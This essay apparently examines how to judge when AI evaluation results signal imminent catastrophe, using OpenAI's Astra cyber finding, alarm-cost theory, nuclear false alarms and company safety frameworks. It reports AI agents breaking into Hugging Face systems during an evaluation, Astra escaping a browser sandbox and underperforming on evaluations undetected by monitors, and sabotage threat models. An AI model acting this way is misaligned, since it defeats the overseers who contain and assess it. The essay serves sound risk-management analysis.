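# Which AI evaluation results should count as a sign of imminent catastrophe?

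## What would make a test result a sign of imminent catastrophe?

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) test their models for abilities that could help cause mass harm, such as designing a biological weapon or breaking into the computers that run a power grid. Some governments run similar tests. Specialists call a planned test of what a model can do, or of what it tends to do, an evaluation. Most results only need to be recorded in a report. A few may require an emergency response, and whoever has the result must work out which kind it is, sometimes within days.

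In early August 2026, staff at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, were testing Astra, a model still in development, and found a large jump in its programming and computer-security skills. On 7 August, OpenAI said publicly in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber ability in its Preparedness Framework. That document is OpenAI's frontier safety framework, a published policy on managing catastrophic risk from its most advanced models. A model counts as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems with no human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target given only a stated goal.

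A developer with a finding like this has roughly five things it can do, and they combine:

- Carry on as planned, on the view that existing protections are enough.
- Add safeguards, such as closer monitoring, tighter security, or training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests.
- Pause. This can mean stopping training, stopping the company's own staff from using the model, delaying its release, or opening it to a few vetted users only.
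- Tell the government, which can test the model itself or prepare defences.
- Warn the public.

OpenAI published the finding, halted internal work on Astra that fell short of new security rules, monitored every use in which the model acted on its own, and promised government agencies a chance to test it. It then released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the notice, and listed the protections and remaining concerns in its *Safety overview* (2026). Google instead kept its Gemini 4 Argon model from the general public for a time, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic delayed a release in November because its misuse classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous requests, were not good enough. OpenAI admitted that the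 limits on Astra would also block some legitimate work by people defending computer systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

The right response to a test result depends on how far the result is from an actual disaster, which the score alone does not measure.

### Models, agents and kinds of evidence

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights, which are set during training and hold what the model has learnt. Anyone who obtains a copy, including by theft, can run the model if they have enough computing power. With some further training, they can also remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests, as the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, pointed out in a 2024 primer on AI safety commitments.

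By itself, a model only produces output such as text. It becomes an agent, a system that acts, when it is connected to tools that let it run programs, browse the web or send messages. Developers usually run untested agents in a sandbox, a computing environment that is supposed to be cut off from the internet and the company's other systems, to contain anything that goes wrong.

Evidence that a model is dangerous can come from capability evaluations (what it can do), propensity evaluations (what it tends to do), or unplanned incidents. The Astra case includes all three. For capabilities, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a set of exercises in turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second set from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs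 web-page code in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this set than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unreported flaws.

A model's ability to carry out a cyberattack doesn't show whether it would, so OpenAI also set traps, or "honeypots". It gave each model very hard security tasks and left the surrounding infrastructure open to attack as a tempting shortcut. With production safeguards off, Sol tried the shortcut in 56% of the tests. Astra, the stronger model, never did. This is consistent with *PropensityBench* (2025), a set of tests of unsafe tendencies, which found that a model's general ability was largely unconnected to how readily it acted unsafely. Astra's clean record calls for some caution, though, because when OpenAI's testers told it to underperform on evaluations, it could do so without the monitors catching it.

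The traps copied a real event. In the weeks before the Astra finding, OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a security evaluation. Astra took no part. An incident like this is messy evidence because nobody controlled the conditions. Its great advantage over a test is that the ability, the behaviour and the failed barrier all occurred together in the real world, so we don't have to guess whether they would.

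### How bad and how soon

"Catastrophic" has no agreed threshold, so people who disagree about whether a test result points to catastrophe may disagree only about how much harm the word implies. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in property damage. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic reserves "catastrophic risk" for existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems, and declines to adopt any statute's figure. Its benchmark for new kinds of chemical and biological weapon is consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Official counts put deaths from COVID-19 at about seven million, some 140,000 times the Californian number. An AI-assisted attack that killed sixty people would be a catastrophe under SB 53 but fall far short of one in Anthropic's usage.

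"Imminent" causes more trouble, because it has two senses that can come apart. Harm can be imminent because it is close in time, as when an attacker is already inside a water company's network with an AI agent doing the work. A threat can also be imminent because the last good chance to prevent it is about to pass, even if the harm itself is years away. (The law has tests of imminence of its own.)

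The theft of a model's weights is the plainest case of losing the last chance to prevent a catastrophe. Perhaps nobody will be hurt for a long time afterward, but the developer cannot get the weights back out of the thief's hands. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) likewise says that when a developer publishes weights on purpose, the risks spread across borders and cannot be reversed. One threshold in Anthropic's policy covers a subtler case, AI systems that could commit sabotage which "irreversibly and substantially" raises the odds of a later global catastrophe, for example by tampering with how a company trains its next generation of models. The damage would come later, but the chance to prevent it would be lost when the tampering went unnoticed.

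In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) include this last-chance sense in their case for raising an alarm before any harm has occurred. They would raise one when three conditions hold: the window for intervening is narrow, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts, and no single party can see both the path to the harm and the harm itself. Together these conditions are demanding, and they need to be, because somebody can always argue that now is the final moment to act. It is fair to ask anyone who argues this to name the option that exists today and will be gone tomorrow. For example, a developer that releases a model through its own servers can still withdraw it next week, but loses that option once it publishes the weights or lets someone copy them.

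### From a result to a catastrophe

Several conditions must all hold for an ability measured by a test to lead to disaster. The model must really have the ability. A person or the model itself must be disposed to use it for harm and have access to what the harm requires. The safeguards must fail, and there must then be too little time to respond.

On disposition, OpenAI plans for two routes to severe harm from Astra: a malicious person using the model, and the model taking unauthorised actions with no malicious person involved. The access required depends on the route. Someone planning a poisoning needs an account or a copy of the weights, and then a laboratory and materials, while a misbehaving agent needs tools, passwords and a network connection.

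Safeguards come in layers, and developers can test each one. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into breaking its rules, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, up from 59% for Sol. About one request in twelve still got past Astra's refusals, which is why classifiers and monitoring are used as further layers. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse a model depends mainly on its safeguards, and that whether its makers lose control of it depends on careful training and their willingness to hold it back.

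Time is the condition that people most easily forget. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI now aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system surfacing something worrying. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, and staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to stop the activity. An hour is quick by the standards of corporate security, but a software agent can do a great deal in that time. The whole industry faces the same problem. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing the growth of capabilities so that prevention has time to keep up.

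Because every condition has to hold, the probabilities multiply:

P(catastrophe) = P(capability) × P(disposition) × P(access) × P(safeguards fail) × P(too late to respond)

Each factor's probability assumes that the earlier factors hold, so the probabilities can be multiplied. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ability is certain, and that there is a 50% chance that someone tries to use it for mass harm this year, a 20% chance that they get the access they need, a 10% chance that the safeguards then fail, and a 50% chance that the response comes too late. The overall risk is 0.5%. If that same person steals the model's weights and already owns the necessary equipment, the probabilities of access and safeguard failure both rise to 100%, and the overall risk rises fiftyfold to 25%, even though the test score is the same.

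A high score in virology raises the first factor and leaves the rest about where they were. With hacking, the factors move together, because a model that can break out of a sandbox can get its own access and defeat its own safeguards. In expert-led tests, Astra built a chain of exploits that escaped a web browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying machine. A result like that deserves a faster response than an equally impressive score in biology, even if the worst case in biology is deadlier.

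Most evaluations examine only one link, usually capability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) notes this focus and shows that systems with similar abilities can perform differently because their tendencies differ. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that judging how likely an ability is to cause harm requires assessing the system's propensity to use it, and that the science of doing so is young. Testing a model's capability and propensity still won't show whether a thief could reach its weights, because that depends on locks, staff and networks.

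### A weapons test on an isolated server

Suppose a model scores 60% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of weapons-related knowledge, while it sits on a server with no network connection, where a dozen vetted employees can use it. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports that human experts scored 22% on this test and that gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, scored about 41%.

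The 60% score is weaker evidence than it sounds that the model can help build a biological weapon. The Carnegie Endowment's primer describes the experiment that would settle the matter: give determined novices basic equipment and the model, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that has no model. Nobody can run that experiment. Researchers can approximate it with laboratory tasks on a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, but this is slow and expensive, so developers mostly ask the model questions instead. Answering questions is easier than coaching a novice through the real work, so a model that fails the test probably can't do the coaching, but passing doesn't show that it can. The 60% score removes one reason to think the model can't help, and proves little else.

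| Condition | On the isolated server | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Possible; the test cannot exclude it | Novices succeeding at laboratory tasks with the model's help |
| Disposition | Unknown; the test did not examine it | A malicious employee, or signs that the model pursues harm unprompted |
| Access | Missing for outsiders | Release, theft of the weights, or a network connection |
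| Failed safeguards | Missing while the isolation holds | A breach of the server, or a jailbreak after release |
| Too little time | Missing; staff can switch the server off | The weights leaving the building |

So the result is a good reason to add safeguards before anyone connects the server to anything, and perhaps to tell the government, but it is not a sign of imminent catastrophe in either sense. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar finding from 2025, when several companies' tests could not rule out that new models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. The companies released the models with extra protections.

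This example is reassuring almost entirely because the model is isolated, and isolation can be weaker than it looks. One employee could end it by copying the model onto a hard drive. A model with strong hacking skills might also end it if the server is less cut off than its owners believe, as the sandbox was in the Hugging Face incident. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites insiders who describe their companies' unreleased models as hard or even impossible to contain in internal tests, and an Anthropic spokesperson who said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

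The 2026 Singapore Consensus puts downloadable models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, within about a year of the 60% result anyone will be able to download a model that does as well and use it without going through a company's server, where requests could be blocked. Some defences, such as screening orders to companies that make DNA, have to be in place before then, so the test result gives a rough deadline for them.

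## How do the costs of false and missed alarms set the threshold?

Whether a 0.5% risk of catastrophe is enough to stop work on a model depends on what stopping would cost and how much harm it would prevent. Weather forecasters have a standard way to make this comparison, and Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, explain it with Aesop's fable. Suppose the shepherd boy thinks there is a probability p that a wolf is near. If he keeps quiet, the expected cost to the village is p × L, where L is the value of the sheep it would lose. If he cries wolf, the villagers drop their work and run up the hill, which costs them C whether or not there is a wolf. Calling them is the cheaper choice when C is smaller than p × L, so the rule is:

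respond if p > C / L

In Roulston and Smith's analysis of the boy who cried wolf, responding to an alarm costs $60 of the villagers' time and losing the sheep costs $600, so the boy should call whenever he thinks a wolf is more than 10% likely. Up to nine in ten of his alarms could then be false and still be worth raising, but the villagers in the fable stopped responding after two or three false ones.

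The fable assumes that the villagers always save the sheep. A response to an AI test result may only partly work, so L has to mean the loss that the response would avert. If a pause would prevent only half the harm, the probability needed to justify it doubles.

Each response therefore has its own threshold. Closer monitoring of a model takes some staff time and is worth doing on thin evidence. Withdrawing a model that millions of people use is far more disruptive and requires a much higher probability of catastrophe. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, applies the same reasoning to if-then commitments, which are promises to take a named measure if a named capability appears. He wants the reduction in expected damage to outweigh the measures' downsides, including the benefits people lose while they wait. Quick, cheap measures need no such promise, because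 a developer can take them as soon as a risk looks somewhat plausible.

The American missile-warning system of 1979 and 1980 had a ladder of this kind. According to *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), officers held 1,500 to 2,000 conference calls a year about signals from their sensors. They judged fewer than 100 of those events to be a possible threat to North America. Before 1980 they had never reached the top step, a conference that includes the president.

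### What one positive test is worth

To use the rule, we need to turn a test result into a probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model in 1,000 would lead to a catastrophe if nobody intervened. A test flags 90% of the dangerous models, but it also flags 5% of the harmless ones. This is what happens to 100,000 models:

| | Dangerous models | Harmless models | Chance that a model in this row is dangerous |
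|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by one test | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| Flagged by two tests with independent errors | 81 | 250 | 24% |
| Flagged by two tests that share half their false alarms | 81 | 2,498 | 3.1% |

If 1 in 1,000 models is dangerous, and a test flags 90% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones, a flagged model has only about a 1.8% chance of being dangerous. This is because the harmless models it flags far outnumber the dangerous ones.

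Suppose that a pause costs 1 unit and would avert a loss of 1,000. Its threshold is 1/1,000, or 0.1%. A single positive test justifies the pause, because it puts the probability at 1.8%, about eighteen times the threshold. A response that costs 100 units, such as withdrawing the model from every customer for months, has a threshold of 10%, so at 1.8% it is a mistake, even though the danger may be real. A negative result lowers the probability to about 0.01%, a tenth of the threshold for a pause, so neither response is justified.

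Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, gives a general condition for when acting on a warning system's alarms beats never acting. With H for the share of real dangers it catches, F for the share of harmless cases it flags, s for how common the danger is, and r for C / L, the condition is:

H / F > [r / (1 − r)] × [(1 − s) / s]

In the example, H / F is 90% divided by 5%, or 18. The pause needs a ratio above 1, and the expensive response needs one above 111. To justify the expensive response on its own, the test would have to cut its false alarms from 5% of harmless models to about 0.8% while still catching 90% of the dangerous ones. The required ratio rises as dangerous models become rarer, so if only one model in a million were dangerous, even the pause would need a ratio of about 1,000.

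### Why a second test may add little

If a second test with independent errors is also positive, the probability rises to about 24%, well above the 10% needed to justify the drastic response. It therefore makes sense to pause after the first positive result and run the second test during the pause, before taking that step.

AI tests often share their errors. Two biology tests may both use written questions drawn from the same published literature, and a model that has only book knowledge will do well on both. If half of the harmless models that test positive on one also test positive on the other, two positive results give only a 3.1% probability that the model is dangerous, and the expensive response is still a mistake. A model that hides its abilities can also get a false negative on both. A better second check would be a different kind of test, such as a laboratory trial with novices.

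A nuclear false alarm on 3 June 1980 shows how shared errors can look like confirmation. A screen at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American nuclear bombers, showed two missiles coming from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes, bomber crews had orders to board their aircraft and start the engines. Ten minutes after that, a screen at the Pentagon's command centre also showed 200 missiles. But both screens took their figures from messages sent by NORAD, the joint US–Canadian air defence command, and a faulty chip was putting stray 2s into those messages.

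The satellites and radars didn't depend on the chip, and they showed no attack. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* faults the officers for giving the screens so much weight when they could also see the sensor data. It still took 33 minutes to end the alert. Officers had used the same cross-check faster in November 1979, when a simulated attack got into the live system. Defense Secretary Harold Brown's account, attached to Odom (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*, says staff dismissed that warning in under six minutes, partly because the satellites and radars had detected nothing.

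### What each error costs

A false alarm about an AI model delays work and deprives people of any benefit from the model. A false alarm can also be dangerous in itself. After the false missile warning of 1979, the United States launched ten fighter aircraft and an airborne command post, and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to President Carter of "a tremendous danger", according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

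If a careful developer pauses, a careless rival that keeps going gains ground and may develop the same dangerous ability. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, accept that a company will consider whether a competitor is about to release a similar model. They also point out that if every company discounts its own risk because others will create it anyway, each can justify being reckless. A developer that counts lost ground as a drawback of pausing should be able to name the rival and say how far behind it is.

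The main cost of a missed alarm is the harm itself, which may be irreversible. Another cost is lost time. A late alarm leaves less to save, so L shrinks, and a response that was clearly worthwhile a month ago may be pointless now. Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, give the example of the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, where a blowout killed eleven workers in 2010. The general alarm was off because managers did not want false alarms to wake people at 3 a.m., and this may have contributed to the deaths.

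False and missed alarms also hurt different people. A false alarm immediately loses the developer sales and angers its customers, while most of the harm from a missed alarm falls on strangers. If a company counts only a tenth of that harm as its own, its threshold for acting will be ten times too high from everyone else's point of view. This is a good reason not to let companies set their thresholds alone.

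### Do repeated warnings lose their force?

The harm from false alarms that people raise most often is lost credibility, and researchers have measured it. American tornado warnings are a good case to study because about three in four are false.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people what they had done after a recent severe-weather warning. The share of false alarms in a county predicted whether people protected themselves, but not how common they thought false alarms were. The researchers also discuss earlier work by Simmons and Sutter that linked higher false-alarm ratios to more deaths and injuries, but they report that much of the older research, on hurricanes and floods as well as tornadoes, found no such effect.

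*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reached the opposite conclusion. In four surveys of about 4,160 people in the southeastern United States, neither the actual false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were even more likely to take shelter. But the average participant lived in a county where nearly nine in ten warnings were false, so the surveys mostly compared people who had many false alarms with people who had even more. They could easily have missed an effect that sets in at lower false-alarm rates.

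Tornadoes are also familiar, and sheltering from one usually takes little time. An AI emergency would be unfamiliar and the response could be expensive, so it is more like a dam failure. The magazine Nautilus reported that Carnation, Washington, had eight false dam-failure sirens in four years. The first, in July 2020, filled the roads with people trying to escape. When later sirens sounded, the mayor would drive to the evacuation site and find nobody else there. This is only one town's experience, and the local senior centre says the alarms left it better prepared. But the UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) also concludes that warnings with many false alarms become less effective over time, though it adds that openness from the agencies responsible can help preserve trust.

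Trained staff with written orders can keep responding to alarms even after a false one. On 6 June 1980, three days after the first false alarm, the faulty NORAD equipment produced another. Strategic Air Command again sent its crews to their aircraft within two minutes, and stayed on alert for 13 minutes after the other command centres had dismissed the threat. Fixed procedures kept alarm fatigue from weakening the response, but left little room for anyone to say that the equipment was probably broken.

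Missed alarms damage trust too. In an online experiment that Nautilus describes, people who received forecasts with many false alarms spent less on protection. People whose forecasts often missed extreme seasons spent more, with or without a warning, because they no longer trusted a forecast of safety. If an AI company misses a real danger, people may not believe its next clean test result.

If fatigue is real, how much should it change the threshold? Roulston and Smith work through a simple case in which the share of people who respond equals w, the probability at which the forecaster starts to warn. Someone who warns at 10% gets a response from 10% of the public, and someone who waits for 90% gets 90%. If every forecast probability is equally common and responding costs almost nothing, the warnings avert this share of the total loss:

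w × (1 − w²)

This share is largest when w is about 58%, close to the 60% that Britain's weather service used for its early warnings of severe weather. The basic rule would have put the threshold near zero. The result depends heavily on an assumption about how false alarms affect people's response to warnings, a link that Roulston and Smith say is poorly understood. When the danger is rare and the public is very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold saves less than 5%, because forecasts are hardly ever confident enough to make people act.

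For AI developers, this adjustment applies only to responses that need others to believe the warning. A company can tighten its security or stop a training run whether or not the public trusts it, so the plain C / L threshold still applies to those responses. A public warning needs a higher threshold. The threshold for telling a government agency lies somewhere between the two, and the company can give the agency a probability, as Roulston and Smith recommend to forecasters. A warning without a probability depends on the company's guess about what a response would cost the agency, and the agency can't see that guess. If the company says "about 2%", the agency can compare that figure with its own costs.

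### Should the threshold be a probability?

American aviation regulators allow failures that would prevent safe flight no more than once in a billion flight-hours. For each nuclear plant, British regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Koessler and colleagues call limits like these risk thresholds, because they set the maximum acceptable probability of a harm of a given size. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of ability at which a developer says it needs stronger safeguards.

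Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds address harm, which is what society cares about. A company can measure the risks of hacking and biological weapons in the same units, and so avoid spending heavily on the smaller danger. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. Capability thresholds leave out likelihood, so a company that considers only whether an ability could cause disaster may restrict a model that few malicious people could ever access.

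An obvious objection is that nobody can estimate the probabilities, because AI has few incidents to learn from, whereas aviation has decades of accident records. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might want to misuse them. A company under commercial pressure can also lower an uncertain estimate until it falls below the limit. Koessler and colleagues suggest having a different assessor estimate each step, such as acquiring a pathogen or releasing it, so that no single person can control the overall estimate.

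Even with perfect estimates, people could disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of industries and countries in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

As a compromise, they recommend that developers use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds from day to day. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from an industry body, also treats capability thresholds as the workable option until risk estimates improve. Practice has changed little since. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework at 0% for stating its risk tolerance in numbers, because the framework describes severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds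 of billions of dollars in damage, but gives no probability. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers still mostly use capability as a proxy for risk.

The objection is much stronger against some decisions than others. Suppose, in the earlier example, we know only that between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 models are dangerous. After one positive test, the probability of danger is then between 0.18% and 15%. That whole range is above the pause's 0.1% threshold, so pausing is right. The expensive response's 10% threshold falls within the range, so that response could be right or badly wrong. Not knowing the exact probability therefore doesn't justify skipping the pause, but it does give a developer good reason to look for better evidence before choosing the expensive response.

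Setting a capability threshold also involves weighing false alarms against missed ones. A company that promises to pause only when a model reaches a certain score is acting as if the risk outweighs the downsides of pausing at that score but not below it. The company has made this estimate without writing it down, so outsiders cannot check it.

### Does an enormous loss justify acting on any probability?

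If a catastrophe would kill everyone, L is so large that C / L falls almost to zero. The argument that any probability then calls for a response is partly right, because a larger loss lowers the threshold. In the example, someone who puts the loss at 10,000 instead of 1,000 gets a threshold of 1% for the expensive response, so a single positive test is enough. Two people can therefore agree about a test and still disagree about what to do, because they disagree about how much is at stake.

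There is also a case for setting the threshold lower than the level that minimizes average losses. In Stephenson's example, a hazard strikes on one day in thirty. A forecaster who wants the lowest average loss should accept false alarms on 8% of the safe days, but one who wants to limit the damage in the worst months should accept them on 23%.

But a very low threshold is different from no threshold. The response can bring on a catastrophe too, for instance if a pause lets a careless rival take the lead. Call the probability of this q, and suppose that the resulting disaster would be as large as the one the response prevents. The rule becomes:

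respond if p > q + C / L

As L grows, C / L shrinks toward zero but q stays the same. When the chance of disaster on one side is one in a billion, nobody can say whether the chance on the other side is larger or smaller, so we can no longer use the size of the loss to decide what to do. Stephenson also points out that real losses have an upper limit, so C / L never reaches zero, and the probability of a sufficiently unlikely event will always fall below it.

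A threshold of zero would also make the tests useless. Every AI model has some chance of causing a catastrophe, so the alarm would sound for all of them, whatever their results. In Roulston and Smith's model, people no longer respond to warnings at this threshold.

Still, people more often make the opposite mistake. Roulston and Smith cite insurance research that found people are reluctant to protect themselves against unlikely disasters, even very large ones. Precautions that take little money or effort and carry little risk of their own, such as limiting which employees can copy a model's weights, are worth taking for every advanced model before any test results are in.

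## Which test results trigger action under AI companies' own rules?

Some protections are too slow or too expensive to adopt on a hunch. Securing a model's weights against a foreign intelligence service can take years, and a company that has just finished a model and set a launch date is in a poor position to decide whether to hold it back. With if-then commitments, the company makes that decision earlier. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and has since joined Anthropic, explains in the Carnegie Endowment primer that the developer also promises to delay release, or development itself, until the protections for the named capability are in place.

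Karnofsky's example is a model that could coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may offer such a model only if even determined users would reliably fail to get this coaching, and may store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. In practice, a developer that can't meet these conditions would have to stop before the model reaches this ability, when tests show that it is getting close.

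People who disagree about how near the danger is can still accept this arrangement. It requires little more than running some tests until a model shows the dangerous ability, and protections once one does, even if that happens next year.

### Tripwires and limit evals

Karnofsky calls the capability named in such a promise a tripwire. He thinks a good tripwire is a capability that could plausibly lead to harm, requires protections that are hard to put in place, is clear enough to design a test around, and might arrive soon. The potential damage must also be very large. He looked for a nontrivial chance of losses above $100 billion, or a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion, after allowing for society's countermeasures. Fraud is a weaker candidate once countermeasures are considered, because banks would probably improve their detection after the first incidents.

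His provisional list has six capabilities. Two are advising a non-expert on a chemical or biological weapon and helping a moderately funded state build far more damaging ones. Another two are strengthening such a state's hacking operations and greatly speeding up the discovery or use of unknown software flaws. The last two are making professional persuasion much cheaper and automating AI research.

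Most tests are far easier than any of these feats. Karnofsky therefore pairs each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. For the weapons tripwire, the model might have to guide an amateur through an entire harmless laboratory project that is as difficult as making the weapon.

Limit evals are expensive, so teams ordinarily use them as a guide for designing cheaper tests. A team looks for an easier task that any model able to pass the limit eval could also do. It is reassuring if a model fails that task, but if the model passes, as with the virology test, the team needs a harder one. A model that passes the limit eval itself might still be unable to cause a disaster outside the laboratory, but no harder test is left that could show this. Karnofsky argues that the developer should then assume there is a strong possibility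 that the model has the capability, and pay for the protections.

The primer suggests a way to find good, cheap tests. Researchers let one group of novices chat with a human expert, who stands in for a future AI model, while another group works without one. They then use the transcripts to see where the help mattered most. Researchers can ask a model the same questions, for instance by having it diagnose a problem from a photograph of a novice's half-finished work.

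A developer can also leave a buffer by acting when a model seems near the tripwire. Under the rule-out standard, a strict version of this approach, the developer puts safeguards in place as soon as it cannot rule out that the model has the dangerous capability. OpenAI applied this standard to Astra in August 2026.

### Anthropic: four thresholds and no fixed tests

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as the latest version on 2 December. It has four thresholds:

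- **Known kinds of weapon.** The model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon and use it.
- **New kinds of weapon.** The model can replace the scarce specialists, perhaps a few hundred in the world, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.
- **Sabotage.** People rely heavily on the AI system and give it access to sensitive assets, and it could plausibly use that position to make a later catastrophe much likelier.
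- **Automated research.** AI can do, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons, energy or AI itself. For now Anthropic tests only for AI research.

The sabotage threshold depends on both what a model can do and how people use it. A company could cross it without training a new model, by giving an existing one more authority.

Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a threshold has been passed. Its 2023 policy named tests in advance. In October 2024 the company replaced them with a requirement to argue that each model was far enough from the thresholds, because fixed tests could miss new dangers or lead to too much caution, and its best tests changed faster than the board could approve them. So under the current policy, no score triggers action by itself. Staff assemble the evidence, and the chief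 executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final judgement.

The automated-research threshold is the closest to being numerical. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if AI capabilities are improving twice as fast as they would without significant AI help. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the pace would fit two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). For the doubled pace to count, it must also be plausible that much of the extra speed comes from automation, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

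Anthropic can meet this threshold by either observing the doubling or expecting it. Expectations matter because a benchmark trend shows faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says the company declared the threshold met in November based on what it expected from future models.

Anthropic lists the responses to crossing a threshold in two columns, one for its own plans and one for its recommendations to the whole industry. For automated research, its own plans include keeping central logs of all critical development work, using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or other AI systems, and publishing risk reports that an outside expert has reviewed. The industry recommendations are much more demanding. A developer should be able to argue that even the best-resourced states could not misuse or steal its models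 to cause a catastrophe, and that its own chief executive could not get round the controls. Anthropic does not promise to meet these recommendations if it would be acting alone.

### OpenAI: High, Critical and a promised revision

OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework graded models as low, medium, high or critical. The present version, introduced in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), keeps only High and Critical and applies them to three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In biology, High means that a model gives novices real help in creating a known threat. Critical means that it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the engineering work without people. In self-improvement, a model is High if it helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would as an assistant. One way to reach Critical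 is for AI to produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for months.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the associated risks before the company releases a model rated High. A model rated Critical needs such safeguards during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

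*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical reading, notes that the 2025 text did not yet specify how OpenAI would respond to Critical capabilities, the category for its most dangerous models. The framework's stopgap was to halt further development until the company had worked out what safeguards would be adequate. OpenAI was still working out its responses when Astra arrived.

According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI told reporters in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly date from 2023. No new version appears to have come out by early December. OpenAI has instead published related rules in separate documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a legal-compliance document from May 2026, adds risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control.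 OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* followed in September, along with six reports of concerning behaviour by its models.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, comes closest to the promised revision. It divides a model's life into research, staff use and public release, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes how it works in practice. OpenAI trains its most advanced models without an internet connection. If monitoring detects that one has reached the internet, the system alerts security staff and stops the work automatically. A central control can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and the output also stops if the control fails.

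Unlike High or Critical, this trigger responds to an event, so the work stops without anyone having to interpret a test or convene a committee. The C / L rule allows a sensitive trigger here because stopping one research job does little harm.

### Google DeepMind, xAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory

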